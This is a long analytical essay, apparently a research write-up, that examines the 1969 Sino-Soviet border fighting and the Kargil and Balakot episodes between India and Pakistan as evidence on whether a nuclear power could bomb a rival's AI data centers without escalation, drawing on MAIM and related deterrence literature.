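# Limited Military Clashes Between Nuclear-Armed States as Evidence on Striking AI Facilities

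## The argument from past clashes to strikes on data centers

Several pairs of nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly. Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, 2019 and 2025, and Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Himalayas in 2020. Each time the fighting stopped well short of full-scale war, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. This record matters for AI policy because some analysts expect states to sabotage, or even bomb, the data centers in which a rival trains its most advanced AI models. It raises the question of whether one nuclear power could bomb another's data center without starting a full-scale war.

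A war is limited when both sides hold back force they could use. A *limited clash* is fighting between a nuclear-armed pair (two rival states that both have nuclear weapons) that both sides keep well short of their full conventional strength and of nuclear use. In a *bounded strike*, one side deliberately attacks a chosen target and intends the fighting to end there. Historians can establish afterwards whether a clash stayed limited, but a state planning a bounded strike cannot ensure that the fighting will end there, because the state under attack may choose to continue it.

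*Escalation* is an expansion of a conflict's scale, area, targets or weapons. It is inadvertent when a side crosses a limit, or threshold, that it did not mean to cross, such as by launching the first air raid across an international border or the first attack on a city. States seldom announce exactly where their thresholds lie. *Foggy Slope to Armageddon*, an essay in the Indian magazine The Caravan, borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's comparison of escalation to a curved slope rather than a cliff edge. States on the slope can learn how steep it is only by going further down.

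### The stability–instability paradox

The stability–instability paradox is the idea that when nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous, smaller fights become safer to start. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited local aggression more likely, as Krepon recounts in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed the idea in a 1965 essay, arguing that peace at lower levels of violence becomes less stable as the balance between two nuclear arsenals becomes more stable. Robert Jervis restated it in 1984, writing that the more reliably a military balance prevents all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes "at lower levels of violence".

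*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) traces the reasoning to Europe in the mid-1950s. The United States threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, the threat became much less credible, since the United States was unlikely to risk catastrophe at home to defend France or Germany. The Soviet Union, which had the stronger army, might then seize territory without starting a nuclear war. American planners responded by deliberately making a small war more dangerous. They stationed troops and tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, so that any invasion would involve American forces at once and might escalate out of control.

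Scholars disagree about why limited clashes between nuclear-armed states stay limited. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, uses Christopher Watterson's distinction between a "red-line" and a "brinkmanship" reading of the paradox. On the red-line reading, shared fear of nuclear war limits how far the fighting escalates, and states can fight below that limit with negligible risk. On the brinkmanship reading, there is no firm limit. Any fight may grow into a nuclear war through accident, misjudgment or loss of control, and states exploit that danger to frighten each other into concessions. Johnson holds the brinkmanship view and considers the limit an illusion. He supports this view with two invented scenarios of a war over Taiwan, which he offers as illustrations rather than proof.

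Kapur uses South Asian history to argue for something close to the brinkmanship view. He reasons that if nuclear escalation had been very unlikely, India would have used its conventional superiority to punish Pakistani incursions, and the prospect of punishment would have discouraged Pakistan from making them. Instead, Pakistan acted boldly while India held back. Kapur attributes this to the danger that a limited fight could become full-scale and then nuclear, which protected Pakistan as the weaker side.

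The lesson of past clashes depends on why they stayed small. If there is a ceiling, a level of violence below which clashes don't escalate, then every clash that stayed small is some evidence that the ceiling holds, and a planner might try to keep a strike on a data center below it. But if clashes stay small only because both sides fear where they could lead, each past clash could have escalated, and the next carries its own risk.

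Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, turns the brinkmanship view into a formal model in which time is the main source of danger. Two states fight over something that both of them value. At any moment the fight may end by ordinary military means, at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α is a scaling constant. It may also end in a nuclear exchange, at a rate n. The chance of a nuclear ending is n divided by the sum of the two rates:

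n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

Lopsided fights end quickly and leave little time for accidents. When n is small, an even fight (p = 0.5) carries nearly three times the nuclear risk of a fight that the defender has a 90% chance of winning. By this logic, a raid that ends within hours looks fairly safe, provided that neither side regards the prize as a matter of survival, as Schram assumes. He leaves to later research whether a heavier first blow raises the nuclear risk by itself. A strike on AI compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power supply behind AI models, might threaten what a state sees as its survival, and might also be heavy enough to raise the risk by itself.

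### Where physical strikes stand in MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overpower every rival. Rivals who saw this coming would sabotage the state's AI projects first, and the prospect of sabotage should deter states from seeking such control. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation.

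Sabotage can mean many things. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks six of them by severity. For simplicity, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts China as the attacker and the United States as the leader in AI:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace, for instance by hired criminals who cut cables, damage grid connections or even blow up a data center.
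3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
6. Nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across much of the country.

An open conventional strike is therefore the last step before nuclear weapons. Delaney expects China to be much less willing to take each successive step, and thinks it would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to escalate gradually, so that a rival can learn from mild interference what other states will not tolerate.

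If a state's hackers and saboteurs could not do enough damage, it might see few ways other than bombing to ensure its survival, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Data centers would also be exposed targets, because the largest give off too much heat to be easily built underground, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. The idea of bombing them is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an earlier proposal that the parties to an international AI agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Whether MAIM would deter anyone is a separate dispute. Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence.

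### The inference in four premises

To get from the clashes to a strike on a data center, one has to accept four premises.

1. **Nuclear-armed pairs have fought each other.** The evidence is in the histories of 1969, 1999, 2019, 2020 and 2025, with the incidents between Russia and NATO states as a milder comparison.
2. **The fighting stayed limited.** The same histories bear on this, and so does the problem of selection effects: perhaps historians can study these clashes as limited ones only because they happened not to grow.
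3. **It stayed limited for reasons that observers can name.** Candidates include the kind of target, outside mediation and the chance for each side to claim victory. Statistical studies, war games and survey experiments test some of these.
4. **The same reasons would hold for a bounded strike on a rival's AI compute.** The attacks on data centers in 2026 bear on this, as does the particular situation of the United States and China.

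If all four are true, a nuclear power could bomb a rival's data center with a fair chance that the fighting would end there. No single author appears to argue all of this. The argument is assembled here from claims that different people have made for different purposes, few of them with AI in mind.

The least contested part of the argument is that nuclear-armed states have fought each other within limits. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, counted two violent conflicts between nuclear powers before India's air strike at Balakot in 2019. It described both as very limited, credited nuclear weapons for that, and called Balakot the first air strike by one nuclear power on another's territory. Krepon describes Kargil, the Indian–Pakistani conflict of 1999, as limited in time, space and choice of weapons. But in 1998, a year before Kargil, the political scientist Devin Hagerty, whom Krepon quotes,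 wrote that there was no more "ironclad law" in international relations than that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another.

Scholars agree much less on the reasons. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, an article in *International Security*, argues that nuclear deterrence kept India from crossing the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, during the 1999 war. It rejects two other explanations, timely American intervention and Indian concern about looking aggressive. Other scholars attribute India's restraint to military conditions specific to that war. Krepon thought India and Pakistan had been fortunate so far, and counted himself among the pessimists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a study of the same two countries, accepts that nuclear deterrence can help contain violence once it begins, but finds a constant risk that misjudgment, passion, or broken or misused technology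 will cause escalation.

Restraint in past clashes might carry over to Washington and Beijing if it came from nuclear deterrence, which also exists between them. It would not carry over if it came from the military situation at Kargil, and if it came from luck, planners can't count on it happening again. Success in one clash also doesn't make the next one safer. According to an essay in War on the Rocks on Pakistan's military changes since May 2025, the capabilities that make limited war easier to control also make it more usable, and using it more may make it harder to keep limited.

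No one quite claims that the old reasons for restraint would apply to a strike on AI compute, but Hendrycks and Khoja come closest. They expect attitudes to shift until states can justify disrupting a rival's project, and they compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't show how a nuclear-armed victim would respond, and they cite none of the clashes between nuclear-armed states. Another of their examples is evidence against such restraint. To show that a vague red line can still deter, they mention American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. If so, a missile attack on infrastructure in a state's own territory might also cross the nuclear threshold.

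The doubts about this argument mostly concern the stakes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Still, they think either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and they cite American conduct in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that adversaries could accept the danger of nuclear escalation to escape a threat to their sovereignty. These arguments concern the attacker's willingness to risk war, but they also bear on how the target would respond. A state that believes its future depends on AI has strong reasons to retaliate, probably stronger than it would have after an attack on a border post.

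Delaney estimates the probability of a related chain of events. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, about 60% that China would then set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and about 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give roughly 25%. The estimates cover every measure on his list, including cyberattacks, so they are not the odds that a missile strike would stay limited. He is more pessimistic about missiles, noting that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

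### What counts as a major conflict

One of Delaney's reasons for thinking that China might hold back is that nuclear deterrence has held, with "no major direct conflicts between nuclear-armed rivals". He takes this history as a sign that nuclear powers are too afraid of escalation to launch major attacks on each other, while the imagined defender of the four premises takes it as a sign that they do attack each other without severe consequences.

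Much of the disagreement is about what "major" means. Kapur calls a conventional conflict full-scale when regular armies cross official international borders with enough force to threaten the loser with catastrophic defeat, and limited when proxies do the fighting or the regular forces stay below that level. By this standard Delaney is right, since none of the clashes was full-scale. His claim is weaker by a looser standard, because Indian and Pakistani forces fought at Kargil for about eight weeks, in what Krepon calls less than a full-blown war but far more than the usual skirmishing in Kashmir. In a single article, Schram makes the absence of direct great-power conflict the defining feature of the period since 1945 but also treats Kargil as a war in which nuclear-armed states showed restraint.

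Even with an agreed definition of a limited clash, it would be unclear whether a strike on AI compute qualifies. The strike would be tiny in terms of troops or territory, with a few missiles and some wrecked buildings. But Kapur's test is whether the loser faces catastrophic defeat, and MAIM assumes that states will come to see falling behind in AI in roughly those terms. Delaney similarly warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intends.

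## The Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River, part of the border between the two countries. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the American research organization CNA, counts this as the first direct conventional conflict between nuclear-armed states. That summer Soviet officials asked foreign governments and Communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, but of all the clashes between nuclear-armed states, this one is the closest parallel to a strike on AI compute.

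The Soviet Union had a far larger nuclear force than China. By 1969 it had roughly as many nuclear missiles and bombers as the United States. China had tested its first nuclear device in 1964, and the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers.

### The ambush and the larger battle

The two governments disagreed about who owned hundreds of small river islands. The Chinese held that the border followed the main channel, while the Soviets held that it ran along the Chinese bank. Soviet negotiators accepted the Chinese position in 1964, but the talks collapsed before anyone signed a treaty. The islands ceded to China would have included Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an uninhabited strip that the river often covers at high water. Rival patrols met on such islands and fought with fists, clubs and fire hoses. In January 1968 four Chinese died in a skirmish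 on another island, and China's Central Military Commission ordered its northern commanders to prepare a counterattack for a politically advantageous moment.

They settled on Zhenbao, and Mao Zedong approved the plan. During the night before 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto the island, dug foxholes and laid a telephone line to their own bank. Late in the morning, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards marched across the ice in full view. Soviet guards came out to order them off, as they usually did. The front row of Chinese scattered, the second row opened fire, and the hidden soldiers joined in. After nearly two hours, Soviet reinforcements drove the Chinese back to their side of the river. Gerson, using Soviet figures, gives 31 Soviet dead and 14 wounded. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American papers at the National Security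 Archive, puts the Soviet dead at about 50. Chinese casualties are unknown.

Each government blamed the other. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Soviet Diplomatic Note* (1969) summarizes the protest that Soviet diplomats sent that day, which accused a Chinese detachment of crossing the border and opening fire, with support from an ambush on the Chinese bank. Chinese officials held the Soviets entirely responsible. Some Western writers believed the Chinese account, and Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, later portrayed the Soviets as the instigators.

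Historians on both sides now largely agree that Chinese forces planned and carried out an ambush. Goldstein found this consensus when he interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists for *Return to Zhenbao Island*. Yang Kuisong, a historian in Beijing who has worked from Chinese sources, also calls the attack an ambush. The Chinese testimony is more persuasive because scholars in an authoritarian state take a risk when they blame their own government.

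The second battle, on 15 March, is harder to reconstruct. Both governments again claimed to be the victim. Most scholars think the Soviets started it in retaliation, according to Gerson, but there is little documentary evidence. It lasted nine hours and was much larger than the first. The Chinese sent in about 2,000 men, while the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armored vehicles, flew 36 aircraft sorties and fired some 10,000 artillery rounds. They also used the Grad, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, for the first time. Sources differ on whether the Soviet leadership authorized this or a local commander decided alone.

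Casualty estimates for that day vary so widely that it is unclear which side lost more. Thomas Robinson, an American specialist on the conflict, gave 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties in one publication, and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in a later one. Afterwards the Soviets kept their nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting.

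### Why the ambush looked safe

Chinese leaders thought they had planned something close to a bounded strike. The General Staff told the troops to fight quickly, avoid entanglement, withdraw after winning, and bring back photographs or captured weapons as proof. The site also favored them, because Zhenbao lies about 100 meters from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one, and the 1964 talks had strengthened China's claim to it. Premier Zhou Enlai told the regional commander, "We are fighting a local border war," and added that China did not want to expand it.

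The Chinese also believed they had the stronger army along the border. Goldstein cites 47 Chinese divisions in the border regions against 22 Soviet ones, and a Chinese specialist told him that Mao had calculated very exactly that the Soviets lacked the numbers for a serious war. Gerson describes a more even balance, in which China had more men but they were lightly armed and had no motor transport, while the Soviets had the tanks, aircraft and better artillery. Both may be right, since China could threaten to overrun a thinly defended frontier while the Soviets could still bring far more firepower to a single island, as they did on 15 March.

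Nuclear weapons seem to have had little influence on China's decision to carry out the ambush. Gerson finds no sign that China's arsenal emboldened its leaders or that the Soviet arsenal made them more cautious. If so, the stability–instability paradox does not explain the ambush, because China's leaders were not relying on nuclear weapons to keep the fight small. At least one Russian scholar, however, thinks Chinese leaders expected their bomb to prevent retaliation.

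Scholars also disagree about what Mao wanted. Gerson argues that he meant to deter the Soviet Union, which had been building up its forces on the border and in August 1968 had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. In his account, killing a few Soviet guards would show that China could not be bullied. Goldstein, like Yang, puts more weight on domestic politics, because the Cultural Revolution had torn the country apart and a foreign enemy might unite it. Gerson doubts this because Mao had not started such a fight in earlier years, when China was in greater turmoil.

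If deterrence was the aim, the ambush failed badly. Soviet leaders saw China's government as reckless enough to attack a much stronger power, rather than as a frightened neighbor trying to deter them, and they worried that it might do worse if they did not respond. A much larger battle followed within two weeks, then nuclear threats and more clashes along the border. By Goldstein's count, the Soviets added 18 to 20 divisions in their Far East between 1969 and 1972, while China added two in the border region.

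### The Soviet soundings

After the March battles, Soviet leaders combined threats with offers to negotiate. Soviet radio broadcasters reminded Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads and that China had none to match them. When Western newspapers reported a nuclear threat, Soviet officials denied making one. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. In April the Soviets formally proposed talks, and Chinese officials replied by asking them to "please calm down a little". Zhou thought the threats were an empty show.

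Soviet pressure grew over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia, where their crews practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks, armored vehicles and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese force at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, in China's far west, and killed 38 soldiers. According to Yang, the attack surprised Mao. A month earlier, four of China's most senior marshals had reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

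Five days after the Xinjiang clash, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that he could not predict this exactly, but that Washington would view a major conflict with considerable concern and would want to keep out of it. In April, Kosygin's son-in-law and another Soviet official had said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's arsenal, and over the summer Soviet representatives asked the Australian, Finnish and Italian Communist parties similar questions. American officials had raised the idea of joint action against China's nuclear program with the Soviets in the early 1960s, without success.

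The American papers that Burr collected show that officials disagreed about what the lunch meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon on 10 September that Davydov was probably just curious, and that the chance of a Soviet strike was well under fifty-fifty. But Kissinger wrote on a staff memo that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly". He had some reason for concern, because American intelligence had detected in late August that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, a possible sign of preparation for an attack. William Hyland, a Soviet analyst on Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might even solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger also suspected that the Soviets were using the Americans to give the impression that Washington was secretly in on the plan.

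### China's alert

On 27 August the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviets had been asking East European governments about an attack on China. He did not mention that Moscow had also asked the United States. Gerson considers this disclosure the turning point, because Chinese leaders could dismiss radio propaganda but not private inquiries that Washington took seriously. Within two days they ordered mobilization along the border, preparations to evacuate cities and the dispersal of critical industries.

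They also agreed to talk, and Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou stressed that China's nuclear forces were weak and that the country was busy with its own affairs, so the Soviets had little need to attack it. He warned that if they destroyed China's nuclear bases, China "would consider itself at war" and fight to the end. Kosygin assured him that the Soviet Union did not want war.

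The meeting calmed Chinese leaders only briefly. Studying the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September a London newspaper carried an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, who wrote that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, concluded that the negotiations were a cover for a surprise attack. They expected it on 1 October, China's national day. When no attack came, they took this as proof that it was still to come and now expected it on 20 October, when border talks were due to open.

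Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou. On 18 October, Lin sent out orders without asking Mao first, including one for China's missile force to prepare for launch. He insisted that only Mao could approve an actual launch. The order also covered a type of missile not yet in service, so even Lin, the defense minister, did not know exactly what weapons he had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert.

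The Soviet delegation landed safely, the talks began on 20 October, and the fear of immediate attack passed. Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear compellence, meaning the use of nuclear threats to make a state act rather than refrain from acting. China entered the talks and, according to a CIA report of that November, dropped its demand that the Soviets first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. But the threats had frightened Chinese leaders, probably far more than the Soviets intended. If Soviet intelligence had detected China's missile preparations and mistaken them for an imminent launch, Soviet leaders might have struck first.

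### Why the Soviets did not strike

One explanation is that the Soviets were bluffing. Gerson thinks Soviet planners probably considered a nuclear strike among other options, but he finds no evidence that the leadership seriously contemplated one. Soviet behavior fits a bluff. Officials hinted at attack, denied it, repeated their offers of talks and eased off once China accepted. Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, told Nixon at the time that the Soviets were trying to "scare China stiff".

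The main evidence on the other side comes from the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He recalled that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Shevchenko is not an ideal witness because, as Burr points out, he portrayed himself in the memoirs as far less hawkish than he had sounded in September 1969, when he told an American diplomat that the Soviets were prepared to use large nuclear weapons.

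A conventional air strike, which would be closer to an attack on a data center, is harder to dismiss. Gerson sees some evidence that Soviet leaders considered one more seriously, and CIA analysts judged it the most attractive of the Soviet military options. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to real plans, or both.

If Soviet leaders did consider a strike, fear of a long war is the best-supported reason they held back. China threatened to answer even a nuclear attack with a "people's war", in which hundreds of millions of Chinese would draw the Soviets into an endless ground conflict. Shevchenko recalled that the Politburo was terrified of a mass invasion, and that a senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that a few nuclear weapons would hardly destroy a country of China's size. The fear had a basis in geography, since the Trans-Siberian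 Railroad and the cities of Vladivostok and Khabarovsk lay close to the border. Two former Soviet military intelligence officers told Goldstein that their army could not match Chinese manpower there until the mid-1970s. American analysts reached a similar view in 1969 without access to Soviet deliberations. On this account, China held off a nuclear power mainly with infantry, which not every victim of a strike could do.

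The documents don't support the claim that American opposition stopped a Soviet strike on China. The Chinese historian Liu Chenshan has claimed that Nixon threatened nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union. The China Project's *China, Russia, and the legacy of Zhenbao Island* calls his claim controversial but still concludes that American opposition led the Soviets to call off any strike. Gerson found no archival trace of the alleged threat, and American officials had settled on neutrality. The only mention of American nuclear forces he found was a recommendation to raise their alert level if the Soviets used nuclear weapons against China. Stearman's answer in August was mild, and Kissinger did not propose that American diplomats publicly deplore the reports of a planned strike until 29 September, well after Kosygin and Zhou had met. Soviet leaders may still have worried about pushing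 China and the United States together, but that is a much weaker claim.

China's own nuclear weapons may have helped a little to deter a Soviet strike. State Department and CIA analysts doubted that the Soviets could be sure of destroying every one, and a single surviving missile might have reached a Soviet city. But most Soviet military specialists did not expect any to survive, according to Gerson, and China's leaders had little faith in their weapons. In 1968 Mao told a visiting Australian communist that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power". State Department analysts also mentioned that China could rebuild whatever the Soviets destroyed, a problem that an attacker of data centers would face too.

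### What 1969 can show about a strike on AI compute

The fighting supports the first two premises of the argument. Two nuclear-armed states fought repeatedly over several months, one of them with heavy weapons, and stopped well short of full-scale war. But it is poor evidence that an attacker can decide in advance how far the fighting will go. Mao's government chose a brief operation on a nearly worthless island and still could not control how the Soviets responded.

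There is less evidence on strategic targets because the strike never took place. Nobody knows whether China would have carried out Zhou's threat of all-out war, and if the Soviets were bluffing, their inaction is not evidence of what restrains a state that really wants to attack. (The section on selection effects discusses strikes that states considered but never launched.) In 1969 China also could not count on its nuclear force to survive a first strike and retaliate, as a victim with a more secure force could.

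China's reaction to the threat itself is more informative. China put its missiles on full alert only after Soviet officials had talked for months about destroying its nuclear program, not after the battles at Zhenbao or the deaths in Xinjiang. The comparison is imperfect because by October Chinese leaders feared a nuclear attack on Beijing as well as on their nuclear sites. Even so, the most dangerous weeks of the crisis came after the shooting had largely stopped, and they resulted from the threat of a strike that the Soviets may never have intended to make.

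## Kargil in 1999 and Balakot in 2019

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to bomb a nuclear-armed neighbor but never did. India did so in 2019, when its aircraft bombed a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India and Pakistan had fought a far bloodier war in 1999 in the mountains above Kargil, where Indian pilots had orders to stay on their own side of the front. The Kargil war stayed limited in large part because India obeyed that order, even though it was a considerable disadvantage. The 2019 fighting also stayed limited, probably partly because bombs missed their targets.

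### The occupied heights

The Line of Control near Kargil runs along ridges so high and cold that the Indian army used to leave its forward posts there every winter. In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line and occupied about 130 of these posts, at 14,000 to 18,000 feet, according to Lambeth's history of the air campaign, *Airpower at 18,000’* (2012). From there they could shell the highway that supplied Indian troops farther north. Indian sources estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,000 of them. Many wore civilian clothes, and the operation's planners transmitted fake militant radio traffic so that Indian eavesdroppers would mistake the soldiers for Kashmiri insurgents.

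Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in February 1999 their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, had met in Lahore and promised to work for peace. Lambeth thinks the new weapons almost certainly emboldened Pakistan's generals. He believes they expected India to react slowly and foreign governments to impose a ceasefire within a week or so, while Pakistan still held the posts. If he is right, the stability–instability paradox explains this operation much better than it explains the Chinese ambush of 1969.

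Local shepherds noticed the intruders on 3 May. Indian officers at first reported that they would clear the intruders out within 48 hours, but India eventually mobilized some 200,000 troops. Its counterattack began in earnest on 26 May. Infantry climbed toward the posts with support from some of the heaviest artillery fire since the Second World War. They took the Tololing ridge on 13 June and Tiger Hill on 4 July, and had recovered most of the posts by 26 July. Pakistan gave up the rest under American pressure. India officially counted 471 of its soldiers killed and 1,060 wounded. Indian sources put the Pakistani dead at more than 700, though that figure is disputed.

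### The order not to cross the line

Sukumaran (2003), in *The 1962 India-China War and Kargil 1999*, dates the first request for air attacks to 7 May, but the cabinet did not approve them until 25 May. The head of the air force, Anil Tipnis, had insisted on political approval because he thought air attacks near the Line of Control (LoC) could greatly widen the war. At the cabinet meeting, he asked whether his pilots could cross the LoC while attacking targets on the Indian side, and Vajpayee answered, "No. No crossing the LoC."

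The order made the pilots' work harder and more dangerous. They had to attack along a narrow corridor, from one end or the other, and the line they could not cross was unmarked on the ground. Shoulder-fired missiles forced them to stay 6,000 to 8,000 feet above the ridges, where aircraft need more room to turn, which put some targets out of reach. The Pakistani supply base at Skardu, about 170 kilometers from Kargil, was off limits. Lambeth argues that bombing it could have cut off the intruders and spared the Indian army its deadly uphill assaults, but would have risked a wider war.

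India's public promise not to cross the Line of Control won it a reputation for responsible behavior, according to Tellis, Fair and Medby's RAND study *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (2001). The US government stated that, to its knowledge, India had not struck across the line even by accident, which undercut Pakistan's attempt to portray India as the aggressor.

Vajpayee chose to give the order, but circumstances made it easier to keep. The battle was on India's side of the line, so India could win without crossing it. India also adapted after early failures. It lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first three days of air attacks, after which its pilots flew higher, bombed using commercial handheld GPS receivers, and on 24 June used laser-guided bombs for the first time. The mountains also limited the destruction. One Indian airman remarked that the largest target of the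 campaign, a supply camp, would have been the smallest worth bombing in an ordinary war. Nobody can say whether Vajpayee would have kept to his order if the infantry assaults had failed.

Pakistan's air force also held back. Its F-16s usually stayed 15 to 30 kilometers behind the line, and although pilots on both sides sometimes locked their radars onto each other, none fired. Lambeth suggests that India's order may have been the main reason Pakistan's air force stayed out. Kaiser Tufail, then its director of operations, also mentions that the air force could not openly defend the army's soldiers, because the army had planned the operation without it and then disowned them. The army's deception, which was meant to hide the invasion, thus helped keep the air war one-sided, perhaps by accident.

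Tipnis said years later that he had authorized his fighter pilots to chase Pakistani aircraft back across the line if they attacked. India's limit therefore depended on what a few Pakistani pilots did. Vinod Patney, who ran the air campaign, similarly said that escalation is inherent in air power unless only one side uses it, "as happened this time."

India's main limit at Kargil was to fight only on territory it claimed and was trying to recover. An attack on a data center in a rival's homeland would cross that kind of line from the start, which makes Kargil a weaker precedent for such an attack.

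### The reported nuclear preparations

On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said the country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Two days later a Pakistani spokesman said Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then on the White House staff, has said that the CIA's secret briefing for President Clinton on 4 July described Pakistan as preparing nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use. NDTV's *Pakistan was preparing to deploy nuclear weapons against India during Kargil war* quotes him as calling the intelligence "very compelling". In a 2002 paper reported on by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Riedel wrote that the army had acted without Sharif's knowledge.

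The other evidence, which the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood reviews in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), is weaker. American satellites may have detected activity at a missile test range and an air base, but its meaning was uncertain, and both India and General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, denied moving any nuclear weapons. Riedel was in a position to know what the president had read, so his account establishes what American intelligence believed, but not what Pakistani crews were doing.

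The reported preparations at those bases cannot explain Vajpayee's order, which he gave almost six weeks before the CIA's briefing. Fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons in general may have influenced him, as the *International Security* article discussed earlier argues. But Sood says India did not respond to the preparations, so there is little reason to think they restrained India in July.

### From Pulwama to the air strike

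After gunmen stormed the Indian parliament in 2001, India mobilized its army for months but did not attack Pakistan. It also did not attack after militants killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008. But when militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp at Uri, in Kashmir, in September 2016, India responded with an attack. Five teams crossed the Line of Control on foot at night, attacked places where militants were assembling and returned before dawn. India had made such raids before, but this time it announced them.

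On 14 February 2019 a young Kashmiri drove a vehicle full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Most accounts put the death toll at 40, though Sood gives 46. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who faced an election within two months, promised to retaliate.

Air Marshal C. Harikumar, who commanded the Indian air force in the west, described the planning in The Week's *Hit and run* (2020). Officials chose a Jaish-e-Mohammed camp on an isolated hilltop near Balakot, where bombs were unlikely to hit anyone else, and left the mosque, the camp's largest building, off the target list. To draw Pakistani fighters away, they sent six other aircraft toward the city of Bahawalpur, with orders not to cross the border. Early on 26 February, Mirage 2000 jets released five guided bombs while the nearest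 Pakistani patrol was 230 kilometers away. India then put its air defenses on alert nationwide and prepared for full-scale war.

India worded its official announcement to make the raid look small. In its *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019*, the Ministry of External Affairs called the raid a "non-military preemptive action" against a camp in thick forest, far from civilians. It also said the bombs had killed a very large number of militants.

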